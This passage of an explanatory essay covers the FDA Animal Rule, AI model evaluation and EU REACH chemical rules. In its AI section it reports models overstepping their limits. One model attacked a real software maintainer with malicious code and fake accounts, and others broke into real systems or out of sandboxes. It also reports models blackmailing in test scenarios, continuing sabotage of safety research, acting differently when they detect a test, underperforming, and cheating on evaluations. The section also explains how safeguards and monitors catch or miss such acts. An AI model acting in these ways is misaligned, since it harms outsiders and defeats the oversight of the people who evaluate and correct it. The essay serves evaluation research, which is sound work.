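3. The animal studies measure something clearly related to the benefit people want, usually survival or avoiding serious illness.
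4. Data from animals and people allow the company to choose an effective human dose.

The first condition requires an understanding of the mechanism, which the FDA doesn't require for ordinary drugs. As the FDA pointed out, doctors had quinine and a smallpox vaccine before anyone accepted that germs cause disease, and a good human trial can show that a drug works even if nobody knows why. With animal studies, the mechanism is a large part of the reason to expect the same result in people. Soman permanently disables an enzyme that muscles need. Pyridostigmine temporarily occupies some of that enzyme, so that soman can't reach it, and later releases it. People and animals both have the enzyme, so protection in animals is some reason to expect protection in people.

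The second condition also differs from the usual demand for a second trial. Repeating a rabbit experiment makes it less likely that the first result was luck, but it can't show whether the result depends on something peculiar to rabbits. Testing the drug in monkeys helps show this. The FDA first proposed always requiring several species, but allowed exceptions because some microbes infect only one animal besides humans.

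The third condition would have excluded the early evidence for the heart drugs encainide and flecainide, because it showed only that the drugs suppressed irregular beats. A company can't get approval under the rule by showing only that a drug lowers the amount of virus in infected monkeys' blood. The monkeys must also live longer or avoid serious illness.

The company must also test the product's safety in human volunteers as usual, since they can take the drug without being exposed to the poison. It must plan studies to carry out if an emergency makes them feasible and ethical, and the FDA may withdraw approval if those studies fail to confirm the benefit. It must tell patients on the label that the evidence of effectiveness came from animals alone. One commenter asked what good a label would do soldiers who were ordered to take the drug. The FDA replied that labels and conversations with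 medical staff should keep them adequately informed, but information doesn't help much if a soldier can't refuse the drug.

### Was it lawful, and was it sound?

The Public Citizen Litigation Group, the legal arm of a consumer organisation, told the FDA that approving an antidote on animal data would be illegal. It did not elaborate, but an obvious argument is that the statute requires "clinical investigations", which the FDA had always taken to mean tests of effectiveness in people.

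In its 1999 proposal, the FDA said that neither its regulations nor the legislative history had addressed drugs whose effectiveness nobody could ethically test in humans. It argued that never approving such drugs would defeat the purpose of a law meant to protect public health. The statute requires evidence from which experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that a drug will work, and the FDA argued that good animal studies could sometimes justify that conclusion.

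This argument is stronger on the law's purpose than on its wording, and since *Loper Bright* a court would not have to defer to it. But Congress removed much of the doubt in June 2002, when a bioterrorism law signed days after the FDA published the final rule directed the agency to complete it. The FDA had also worried that other companies would offer "good reasons" of their own for skipping human trials. It left them little opportunity to do so by limiting the rule to a short list of dangers and making it a last resort.

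In 1996 the Army applied for approval of pyridostigmine using a surrogate, the drug's effect on an enzyme in human blood, which animal studies had linked to survival. Paul Leber, who ran the FDA division reviewing the drug, objected on scientific grounds. According to Aebersold, he argued that no reasonable person could predict a benefit from this surrogate until someone had shown that it was predictive in humans. Robert Temple, a more senior official, thought that animal data could be sufficient in principle but agreed that the Army's case was not good enough.

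Leber's objection is hard to answer, because anyone who could check predictions from animal studies against human results wouldn't need the animal studies. The four conditions give reasons to expect that a prediction will hold, but it can only be checked later, if people catch the disease and take the drug. The Army applied again under the new rule in January 2003, and the FDA approved pyridostigmine 33 days later, six weeks before the United States invaded Iraq.

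### Raxibacumab: from rabbits and monkeys to a human dose

Five of the 11 people who developed inhalational anthrax after the 2001 letter attacks died, despite antibiotics and intensive care. Antibiotics kill the bacteria but do not neutralize the toxin already in the blood. Raxibacumab is an antibody that blocks the toxin by binding to a protein the toxin needs to enter cells.

The FDA approved raxibacumab in December 2012, as Tsai and Morris (2015) describe in *Approval of Raxibacumab for the Treatment of Inhalation Anthrax*. (Tsai worked for the federal agency that had supported the drug's later development.) The company, Human Genome Sciences, tested the drug in rabbits and cynomolgus monkeys because bacteria and toxin contribute to death in both species much as they do in people. The animals inhaled about 200 times the spore dose that would kill half of them.

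| Study | Survival without raxibacumab | Survival with raxibacumab |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbits, no antibiotic | None | 44.4% (8 of 18) |
| Monkeys, no antibiotic | None | 64.3% (9 of 14) |
| Rabbits, antibiotic started late in both groups | 65% (24 of 37) | 82% (32 of 39) |

The first two results are convincing even with so few animals, because every untreated animal died. But doctors would always give an antibiotic with raxibacumab if they had one, so the FDA also wanted to know whether raxibacumab added any benefit to antibiotics. This was hard to show because prompt antibiotics alone saved nearly every animal. So the researchers waited until 84 hours after exposure, when 42 per cent of the rabbits were still alive, and randomised the survivors to the antibiotic levofloxacin with or without raxibacumab.

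The difference of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07), and the data are compatible with effects ranging from slight harm to a gain of about 37 points. The FDA's advisers still voted overwhelmingly that adding raxibacumab would benefit patients. They had good reasons, including the drug's mechanism and its results when given without antibiotics, but the evidence was weakest for giving it with antibiotics, as doctors would.

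Different species clear an antibody from the blood at different speeds, so the company could not base the human dose only on the animals' dose per kilogram. It measured blood levels of the antibody over time in infected and uninfected animals and in healthy people. The FDA requires human exposure to match or exceed the exposure that protected the animals, and it accepted 40 milligrams per kilogram on this basis. Safety trials included more than 300 healthy adults, and the main finding was an occasional mild to moderate rash.

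The studies of delayed treatment, and others to explain brain lesions in some animals that died after taking the drug, added two years and more than $10 million to the process.

By 2015 GlaxoSmithKline, which had bought raxibacumab's developer, had given the FDA a protocol for studying the drug in the next anthrax emergency. Everyone in the study would receive the drug, so researchers could only compare survival with that of earlier patients, who may have had different anthrax strains, levels of exposure and care. The FDA had warned in 1999 that studies with historical controls are difficult to interpret.

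### Antibody levels as a bridge

Animal results for a vaccine must be linked to humans differently, because the dose matters less than the immune response to it. In November 2015, the FDA approved BioThrax, an anthrax vaccine first licensed in the 1970s, for people already exposed to anthrax. They would receive it with a course of antibiotics, usually 60 days long, and the vaccine would protect them from any spores that remained afterwards.

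Beasley, Brasel and Comer (2016), in *First vaccine approval under the FDA Animal Rule*, describe the animal evidence for the anthrax vaccine. Researchers vaccinated rabbits and monkeys twice, four weeks apart, diluting the vaccine by as much as 256 times so that some animals would be poorly protected. They then measured how well each animal's blood neutralised anthrax toxin, compared with a standard sample. On day 70 they exposed the animals to anthrax spores. In each study, the strongest vaccine protected every animal, and survival fell with dilution.

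The researchers could then estimate the chance of survival at each antibody level. Rabbits had a 70 per cent chance of surviving if their blood was 0.56 times as potent as the standard, and monkeys had the same chance at 0.29. The FDA considered 70 per cent a reasonable benefit and used the higher threshold, 0.56, for people. Healthy volunteers who had three doses averaged 1.67 on day 42, about three times the threshold. In a second trial, enough volunteers were still above 0.56 on day 63 to meet the trial's target.

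Nobody knows the human survival curve, and it may differ from both the rabbit and monkey curves, which differ from each other. Still, there is good reason to think that the antibodies themselves provide the protection. Raxibacumab, an antibody against the same toxin protein, saved animals that had never been vaccinated. If antibody levels had only been a sign of a healthy immune system, supplying the antibody alone should not have worked.

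According to Beasley and colleagues, the FDA doesn't expect the marker used in such a bridge to be a robust surrogate for protection. If it were, the company could use another route to approval and the Animal Rule would not apply, so companies may use the rule only when the link to people is somewhat uncertain.

European regulators have no equivalent rule, but they can approve a product in exceptional circumstances. In July 2020 they approved a two-dose Ebola vaccine by comparing immune responses in people and animals, without a trial during an outbreak. In *Vaccine Licensure in the Absence of Human Efficacy Data*, Finch, Martinez and colleagues (2022) mention a similar Canadian route but knew of none in Africa, where most Ebola outbreaks happen.

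### Eighteen products in two decades

By November 2026 the FDA's *Animal Rule Information* page listed 18 approved products, counting the capsules and injection of the smallpox drug Tpoxx as one. The FDA approved the most recent, a slow-release form of pyridostigmine, in October 2024.

| Threat | Products and year of approval |
|---|---|
| Anthrax | Raxibacumab (2012), Anthrasil (2015), BioThrax (2015), Anthim (2016), Cyfendus (2023) |
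| Radiation sickness | Neupogen (2015), Neulasta (2015), Leukine (2018), Nplate (2021) |
| Plague | Levaquin (2012), Cipro (2015), Avelox (2015) |
| Smallpox | Tpoxx (2018), Tembexa (2021) |
| Soman | Pyridostigmine tablets (2003), slow-release tablets (2024) |
| Cyanide | Cyanokit (2006) |
| Botulism | BAT antitoxin (2013) |

Pyridostigmine was the first product approved under the Animal Rule, on 5 February 2003, according to the FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Animal Rule Approvals*. It had been sold for muscle disease since 1955, and the next two products on the list also used ingredients already approved for other uses. Tsai and Morris call raxibacumab the first new drug approved under the rule, but it was approved nearly ten years after pyridostigmine. Raxibacumab was the first product that was new to medicine, and the first biological one. BioThrax was the first vaccine.

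Approval under the rule has been hard to get. The FDA approved only two products in the rule's first nine years, while the government spent tens of billions of dollars on civilian defences against such attacks. Aebersold cites a 2008 estimate that more than 85 per cent of these products fail during development. More than half of those that succeeded were existing medicines or new forms of them, so doctors already knew a lot about their safety.

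### Tecovirimat: smallpox in theory, mpox in practice

Most of these products have never been tested for effectiveness on a large scale in the emergency they were approved for. Tecovirimat, sold as Tpoxx, has come closest. Smallpox no longer exists outside laboratories, so the developers tested the drug on animals infected with related viruses. *From neglected to notoriety*, a review of mpox research, reports that the evidence included four studies in monkeys given lethal infections and safety data from 359 healthy adults. The review *Monkeypox* reports that at least 90 per cent of treated animals infected with the mpox virus survived, although fewer did if treatment started late.

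Mpox spread around the world in 2022, so researchers could test the drug in people infected with the same virus. The PALM007 trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo randomised 597 patients, mostly children, to tecovirimat or a placebo. CIDRAP's *Mpox drug Tpoxx didn't speed lesion healing in clade 1 patients* reports that sores healed in a median of 7 days with the drug and 8 with the placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Five patients died in each group.

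STOMP, an international trial of 412 adults with the other main strain of mpox, also found no benefit, according to CIDRAP's *Tpoxx doesn’t improve on placebo in achieving key mpox outcomes*. The trial's abstract, *Tecovirimat for the treatment of mpox*, reports that patients on the drug recovered at 0.98 times the rate of those on placebo (95 per cent confidence interval 0.74 to 1.31). Two more placebo-controlled trials found no benefit either, according to *Mpox in Europe, 2022–2026*.

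These trials leave little doubt that tecovirimat doesn't help much with ordinary mpox, but they don't show that it would fail against smallpox, which killed about 30 per cent of the people who caught it. The animal studies measured survival, while the human trials mainly measured how fast patients recovered. With five deaths in each group, the PALM007 results are compatible with anything from a 70 per cent reduction in deaths to more than a threefold increase. Patients also started treatment after falling ill, and late treatment had worked less well in the animals.

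The trial exposed a problem with the human dose. Patients had less of the drug in their blood than studies of healthy volunteers had predicted, and 35 per cent fell below the minimum level thought to be effective. This can happen whenever a company sets a dose using healthy people, as the Animal Rule requires. But low levels probably don't explain the whole result, because patients with more of the drug in their blood did not heal faster.

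Timothy Wilkin of the University of California, San Diego, argued in a commentary on the trial that its result was reason for caution, but that the rule may still be the best option for drugs against terrorist threats. Wilkin added that researchers may need to start field trials quickly in an emergency. A field trial of tecovirimat against smallpox could start only if the disease returned. The FDA has approved only one other smallpox drug, brincidofovir (Tembexa), also under the Animal Rule, and doctors have given it to only small numbers of mpox patients.

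### ZMapp: monkeys could not pick the best treatment

ZMapp, a mixture of three antibodies against the Ebola virus, never went through the Animal Rule, but it had a better test, a trial in people with Ebola. In 2014 researchers reported that it had saved all 18 infected monkeys that received it, even when treatment began five days after infection. The following year doctors tried it on patients in West Africa and the United States. Eight of the 36 who received ZMapp died (22 per cent), compared with 13 of the 35 who had only standard care (37 per cent). The epidemic ended before the doctors could enrol the 200 patients they wanted. They put the probability that ZMapp helped at 91 per cent, short of the 97.5 per cent they had required in advance.

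A larger trial began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. It compared ZMapp with three other treatments, all of which had also protected monkeys. Within 28 days, 50 per cent of the patients on ZMapp and 53 per cent of those on the antiviral remdesivir had died, compared with 35 and 34 per cent of those on two newer antibody treatments. The FDA later approved both newer treatments, and *Uses and Challenges of Antiviral Polyclonal and Monoclonal Antibody Therapies* (Struble, Rawson and colleagues, 2023) lists them as the agency's only approved antibodies for Ebola.

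The Congolese trial shows that monkeys were a poor guide to how well a treatment would work in people and which treatment was best. It doesn't show that ZMapp was useless, because it compared four treatments with one another and had no placebo group. When one drug saves nearly every monkey, a monkey study can hardly show that another drug is better. Raxibacumab's developers had the same difficulty with prompt antibiotics. Researchers also treated the monkeys on a fixed day soon after infection, while many patients reached a clinic after days of illness.

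Researchers could correct the conclusions they drew from monkey studies of Ebola because outbreaks recur, but doctors may get only one chance to learn whether an anthrax or radiation drug works in people. Where supplies and ethics allowed, they would learn more by using a protocol prepared in advance to assign patients randomly to different treatments than by giving everyone the same drug and counting the survivors.

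## Whether tests of AI models predict harm in the world

Researchers can't let an AI model attack real victims to find out how dangerous it is, so they use two main kinds of substitute test. Capability evaluations, such as virology questions or a practice network to break into, measure what a model can do. Staged scenarios, usually set in a simulated workplace or network, measure what it does when it has an opportunity to misbehave. The four conditions in the FDA's Animal Rule identify the main ways a substitute can mislead, although the rule doesn't cover either kind of test.

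### Do researchers understand the route to harm?

Under the Animal Rule, scientists must understand how a poison does its damage. AI researchers come closest to this understanding with cyberattacks, which take place entirely on computers. A model that breaks into a faithful copy of a company's network has taken most of the steps it would take to attack the real one.

Tests of biological knowledge cover only the early steps towards a weapon. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends measuring how much closer a model brings a particular attacker to a particular harm. Evaluators would have to specify who the attacker is, what that person already has, which obstacle the model removes and which remain. For example, advice on growing a virus may be valuable to a biologist with a laboratory but useless to a novice without one.

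Researchers know least about why models misbehave without anyone asking them to. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. It concluded that the models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue the task. It searched its training data for the source of this bias and found no single cause. Pharmacologists can expect pyridostigmine to work in any animal that has the enzyme it protects, but nobody can yet say what feature of a situation makes a model attack a real system.

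### Does the result hold across models and test settings?

The FDA usually wants results from two animal species because the drug must work in humans, a different species. AI researchers have an advantage because they can test the same model that the public will use. The setting does change between the test and the world, so a result that holds in several settings is stronger evidence than one that holds for several models.

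In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a security exercise with internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. No harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). To see whether this was a freak event, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put eight models through 100 simulated exercises with similar temptations. Anthropic built its own version. Four models took both tests:

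| Model | UK AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Anthropic: took any severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Both tests found Mythos 5 to be by far the worst, which is good evidence that it was. The rates of misbehaviour they found for the other models differ widely, partly because Anthropic also counted faking an identity or deceiving a person. Anthropic also warns that its rates are probably inflated, because the AI system running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour.

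Even the ranking of the models changes in other settings. Anthropic gave models ordinary programming jobs that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of a restricted computing environment. It describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to try, but its chart shows a higher rate for the older Sonnet 4.6 (70 per cent) than for Mythos 5 (59 per cent). In a simplified replay of an attack that OpenAI's models had made on the company Hugging Face, none of the eight Claude models in general use attacked.

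### Does the score track real harm?

The Animal Rule also requires an outcome close to the one people care about, usually survival. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, published in 2026 by a biosecurity organisation, ranks the evidence on AI and biological weapons in four tiers, from weakest to strongest:

1. Theoretical arguments, including expert interviews and forecasts. They are cheap and persuaded many people to start work on the problem, but they don't persuade sceptics.
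2. Evaluations, from multiple-choice questions to long tasks in a simulated research environment. One costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run on each new model.
3. Uplift studies in a real laboratory. One large enough to be informative costs millions.
4. Actual incidents and near-misses.

SecureBio compares evaluations to the laboratory-dish studies that drug companies do before human trials. It does not give demonstrations, such as a single alarming transcript, a separate tier of evidence, because it thinks they should illustrate better evidence and not replace it. Even evidence in the top tier might be inconclusive. The first people to attempt an attack with AI help could probably almost have managed without it, so investigators would struggle to prove that the AI made the difference.

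Results from the second and third tiers already differ. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But the 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the only uplift study that SecureBio considers large enough, found that AI had no significant effect on whether participants finished the work. The two studies tested different people on different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the benefit is lost between writing a plan and carrying it out in a laboratory.

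A second experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues shows that asking a model about its conduct can be an even worse substitute. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the record of the July attack up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They added facts to the summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would do harm.

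With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. With 16 added facts, it still attacked in every run, although anyone judging it by its answers would have expected it to stop. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also often attacked where they answered that doing so would harm real people, although the size of the gap between their answers and actions depended on how the researchers worded the question.

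### Correlates of uplift

Regulators could use cheap tests in place of realistic ones if they knew how test scores relate to success in a laboratory. SecureBio proposes running a few large uplift trials and using the results to calibrate benchmarks, which researchers could then run on every new model. It calls the calibrated scores "correlates of uplift", after the antibody levels that vaccine researchers use to predict protection.

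Researchers would need detailed records of how participants used AI, including when its advice saved or ruined an experiment. They would then look for benchmark questions on the same steps. If one model led participants into a common mistake and another didn't, the first should score lower on the questions about that step. Researchers would also need to check whether the difference in uplift between models matches the difference in their scores.

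SecureBio offers this as a proposal and gives no example of a completed calibration. A commenter on its post suggested checking the logs of the existing laboratory trial for errors that newer models would no longer make, but conceded that this would require many assumptions. The trial can't supply a curve by itself, because participants could choose among several companies' models and it produced one result for all of them together.

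The anthrax researchers got their curve by diluting the vaccine, and AI researchers could do the equivalent by giving different groups weaker and stronger models. About 55 per cent of novices without AI managed to grow cells in the 2025 trial. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 70 per cent, researchers would need about 215 people in each group. Testing three models against a group without AI would therefore take about 860 people, more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Detecting a rise in rarer achievements, such as finishing all the central tasks, would take far more.

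Researchers would also easily find a correlation between test scores and uplift, because newer models do better at almost everything. Even scores on a law exam would probably rise with uplift, so the correlation would be hard to interpret. Researchers could rule out such a coincidence, as the raxibacumab studies did for anthrax antibodies, by comparing two versions of one model that differ only in whether they have the relevant biological knowledge. Something like this may be feasible. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that filtering the training data of protein models removed capabilities selectively, though further training might restore them.

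Even a sound curve might not extend to stronger models. SecureBio warns that a model's usefulness can jump once it passes some threshold, as happened with coding agents, and that it may be impossible to predict where the threshold lies.

### Can researchers scale the result to real use?

The Animal Rule's last condition concerns the human dose. For AI capabilities, the nearest equivalent to a dose is the amount of computing power, time and equipment the model gets. UK AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast the field seems to be advancing. A test that gives the model few resources may therefore be of little use in predicting what a well-funded attacker could do with it.

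Predicting how often a model will misbehave requires knowing how often it will encounter situations like the test. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often the conditions in its scenario, such as an impossible task or unclear permission, arise in ordinary use. So nobody can convert the 82 per cent from its test into a number of attacks per year.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in UK AISI's original exercise, which was not a simulation, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. That is 21 per cent, but with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent. This rate applies to security exercises with internet access and the model's cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic also searched 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training,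 and found only the four incidents it had already identified. This search does not give a meaningful incident rate, because few of those runs gave a model both a route to the internet and a reason to attack someone.

Tests of AI models have a poor record on the most direct check of a forecast, which is whether it came true. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release did not warn it of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. It had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real, though it has since added one. UK AISI already had such a test and found, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, that the model attacked outsiders more often than its predecessors did (UK AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

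### When a model recognises the test

AI models can behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. This is a serious problem because it can make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is. Tests of anthrax in rabbits don't have this problem, since a rabbit's response to the disease doesn't depend on whether it knows it is in an experiment.

A model may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. In Järviniemi and colleagues' 100 exercises, Mythos 5 mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test in only 2 per cent of runs. Later Claude models mentioned this much more often, and their attack rate was far lower, at 1 per cent or less compared with 60 per cent. Anthropic may have made its models safer, or the newer models may be better at spotting tests. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell which.

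A model may also behave worse because it has concluded that nothing around it is real. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32 per cent of runs, but in 89 per cent its reasoning correctly described the simulator's responses as fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning did so in 24 per cent of runs, and the other models' in under 10 per cent. In Anthropic's scenario, a model treated at least part of the situation as fake in every run with a severely harmful action.

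During the July incident, Mythos 5 also described its target as simulated, although the target was a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the setting a simulation. A sceptic could object that these attacks are no more alarming than shooting people in a video game. The advice seems right for models that have also called real targets simulated, but it is less convincing where the test contained actual signs that it was a simulation.

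*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its research priorities include tests that still work when a model can detect them.

### Training on the test

Developers can also spoil a test unintentionally by using it to improve the model. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic with scenarios in which a model could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer. The older model Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs. The researchers then trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI had refused to act unethically, and the rate fell to 15 per cent. When the training responses included more of the ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

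Separate audits of the model's behaviour showed no matching improvement. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. A smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people facing their own ethical dilemmas, produced the same gain on the blackmail-style scenarios with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better on an audit.

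So a low score can reflect a real improvement or a narrow one, and to tell which, a regulator would need to know how the developer trained the model. Kutasov and colleagues caution that Opus 4.5's score of zero on these scenarios doesn't guarantee that it is safe in others.

### What a failed test can rule out

Showing that a model cannot do something dangerous is harder than showing that it can. One success shows that the model can do a task, but a failure may only show that the testers wrote poor instructions, withheld a useful tool or stopped too early. The model may also have underperformed deliberately, and a company may have reasons to prefer a low score.

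Successes can be false too. A model may have memorised the answers from its training data, and UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers can usually detect a false success by reading the log or setting a fresh problem, but the log may not show what a model that failed could have done with more time.

SecureBio replies that if a model does badly on a good test even when experts have worked hard to get the best out of it, and clearly lacks certain knowledge, people should become more confident that it doesn't pose the corresponding risk. How much more confident depends on how often a capable model would fail the test. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance beforehand that a model has some dangerous skill. A failure cuts that chance to about 4 per cent if a capable model would fail only one time in ten, but to about 18 per cent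 if it would fail half the time.

Evaluators can estimate how often a test misses bad behaviour by trying it on a model that ought to fail. Anthropic did this with its Hugging Face scenario, using a version of Opus 4.8 that its researchers had deliberately trained to cheat. That model carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs. The zeros for the eight ordinary models are therefore stronger evidence than they would be alone, because the scenario could detect at least one kind of bad model.

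A test that finds no harm is also much better evidence when models cannot reliably tell it from real use than when it is an obvious simulation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four models in realistic tests of this kind, but the result covers only the situations tested. In further tests in April 2026, UK AISI had models take over sabotage that was already under way. Anthropic's Mythos Preview actively continued it 7 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.6 did so 4 per cent of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. UK AISI had also warned in 2025 that its method might not catch a sophisticated model that attempted sabotage only when it was confident of success.

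### Testing the antidote

The FDA uses the Animal Rule to approve treatments, and it requires less evidence to warn people of a danger. So an AI evaluation that does not meet the rule's four conditions may still justify a warning about a model. A developer's claim that a safeguard works is the closest AI counterpart to a drug company's claim that a treatment works.

Anthropic has some evidence of this kind from running its safeguards over the records of its three main incidents to see which would have stopped them. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, though Anthropic had built them to detect such attempts. The cyber filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and a filter on its coding product would have blocked two. A monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning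 led it to treat the target as simulated.

This is a promising start under the Animal Rule's conditions. The mechanism is clear, because ending the session ends the attack, and the outcome is close to the one that matters. But there were only three incidents, all from exercises built by the same outside company. A safeguard also has to work at a setting that legitimate users will tolerate, just as a drug has to work at a dose that patients can survive. The Fable 5 filters flagged more than 40 per cent of the steps in each record, and Anthropic doesn't use them in security testing because they flag so much.

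The Animal Rule requires drug companies to disclose that their evidence comes from animals and to commit to checking the drug in people. An AI developer could likewise disclose that it tested a safeguard against simulated attackers and commit to checking it against real ones. For cyberattacks, at least, the developer would not have to wait long for real cases. Casper and Mindermann report that AI misuse has grown steeply, with cyberattacks among the main examples.

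## Requiring data before sale: REACH tonnage bands and read-across

Until 2007, European law required a company to supply test data on a new chemical once it sold 10 kilograms a year. About 100,000 chemicals were already on the market when that system began in 1981, and companies could go on selling them untested. If the authorities suspected that one of these was harmful, they had to investigate it themselves. They chose 141 for full assessment and had not finished assessing them when the law changed.

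REACH replaced this with a rule known as "no data, no market". Anyone who makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year in the European Union must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply data on its hazards. ECHA checks that the dossier is complete but doesn't have to find the substance safe, and the company can start selling if the agency doesn't object within three weeks. Registration falls short of the approval that a drug needs, and *Use of new approach methodologies (NAMs) to meet regulatory requirements* points out that REACH is not strictly a system of approval before sale.

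The case for the rule is mostly about incentives. A maker knows what is in its product, who buys it and how they use it, and can include the cost of testing in the price. But where the law lets companies sell without data, they have little reason to test, because a clean result won't raise sales much and a bad one could end them. REACH changes this by requiring data before sale. It also applies before anyone has been harmed, which matters for AI hazards that have no harm record. And no public agency could have tested the more than 20,000 substances that companies have now registered.

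The drawback is that companies produce the evidence about their own products, as Monsanto did for glyphosate. The cost is also harder for small firms to bear, although companies that sell the same substance can share it. ECHA's *Third report under Article 117(3) of REACH* found that companies had registered 98 per cent of substances jointly.

### What each tonnage band adds

The amount of data REACH requires depends mainly on how many tonnes of a substance a company makes or imports each year. Each tonnage band adds to the requirements of the bands below it, according to REACHOnline's *Guidance Note on Fulfilling the Requirements of Annexes VI to XI*.

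| Tonnes a year | What the band adds | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Basic properties and short-term hazards | Flammability, skin irritation, mutations in bacteria, harm to water fleas |
| 10 to 100 | Repeated exposure, and a report on safe use | A 28-day study in rats, a first screen for reproductive harm, short-term harm to fish |
| 100 to 1,000 | Longer studies | A 90-day study in rats, harm to the foetus in one species, long-term harm to fish |
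| 1,000 or more | The most demanding studies | Harm to the foetus in a second species, a study of exposed rats and their offspring, sometimes a cancer study |

The lowest band can require even less. According to Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, a company need only supply physical and chemical properties, such as the melting point, for an older substance with no sign of particular hazards.

In the top two bands, companies must propose the longer animal studies to ECHA and wait for its decision, because REACH allows new tests on vertebrates only as a last resort. They can sell the substance in the meantime, so a company may sell thousands of tonnes before anyone has tested it in a 90-day rat feeding study.

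Tonnage is a rough proxy for exposure because, as *Analysis of health concerns not addressed by REACH for low tonnage chemicals* notes, it ignores the substance's properties and how people use it. Five tonnes of a hairspray ingredient may reach more lungs than 5,000 tonnes of a chemical used up inside a sealed plant. The bands also apply to each manufacturer or importer separately, according to *Registration, Evaluation, and Authorization of Chemicals (REACH) Is but the First Step*. If ten importers each bring in 90 tonnes, 900 tonnes of the substance enter Europe with only the data required for the 10-tonne band.

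As a result, little data exists on most substances. The analysis of low-tonnage chemicals found that only 19 per cent of registered substances had data on every area of health concern. For 62 per cent, the data covered only acute exposure, allergy and genetic damage.

The European Commission had been working on a major revision of REACH since 2020. Its internal scrutiny board rejected a first version in September 2025, and on 27 April 2026 Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose a revision. She argued that reopening the law would not help when industry needs certainty (Ranger, *EU REACH regulation*, 2026). The Commission could still demand more data in the low tonnage bands by amending the law's annexes, according to *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (National Law Review, 2026).

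### Reading across from one chemical to another

A company can sometimes avoid running a test by using read-across, which means filling a gap in the data on one substance (the target) with results from a similar one (the source). It needs a hypothesis about why the two should have the same effect, and ECHA recognises two kinds. The first is that both substances turn into the same toxic compound in the body or the environment, and useful evidence for this includes how fast and how completely each one breaks down. The second is that the two are different compounds that act in the same way, which calls for evidence that both do the same thing to cells or organs.

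Similar structure is necessary for read-across but often isn't enough. The solvent hexane damages nerves because the body converts it into a compound that binds to nerve proteins. Pentane is one carbon atom shorter and can't form that compound. In *Read-across for toxicological data gap filling*, Cronin and Schultz (2026) call a large change in effect from a small change in structure an activity cliff. Numerical similarity scores tend to miss these cliffs because they don't account for mechanism. Cronin and Schultz add that toxicologists don't know how common the cliffs are.

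Regulators used read-across to assess isobutylparaben, a preservative. Nobody had measured sperm quality in male rats exposed to it around birth, but researchers had done so for butylparaben and found harm. The two molecules contain the same atoms and differ only in one side chain, which is straight in butylparaben and branched in isobutylparaben. Both mimic oestrogen in laboratory tests, and the body breaks both down to the same acid. Regulators concluded that isobutylparaben would harm sperm too, and in 2023 ECHA listed it as a substance of very high concern. The Nordic Council of Ministers later used the case to test ECHA's method for judging read-across. Such an argument is usually weakest on how quickly the body breaks down each molecule. If the body destroyed isobutylparaben much faster than butylparaben, too little might remain to do harm.

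The isobutylparaben argument used read-across to support a finding of danger. Companies nearly always use it to avoid a test or support a claim of safety, and in those cases a mistaken assumption of similarity leaves people exposed to harm.

ECHA's assessors sort each read-across case by its hypothesis and by whether the company relies on one source substance or a whole group. Each type of case has its own list of points to check. ECHA's *Read-Across Assessment Framework (RAAF)* lists nine points for a case with one source that acts in the same way as the target. The assessor scores each point from 5 (acceptable with high confidence) through 3 (just sufficient) to 1 (not acceptable). Assessors check identity early, and if a company hasn't said exactly what a substance in the group consists of, including impurities, they can't accept it as a source or a target.

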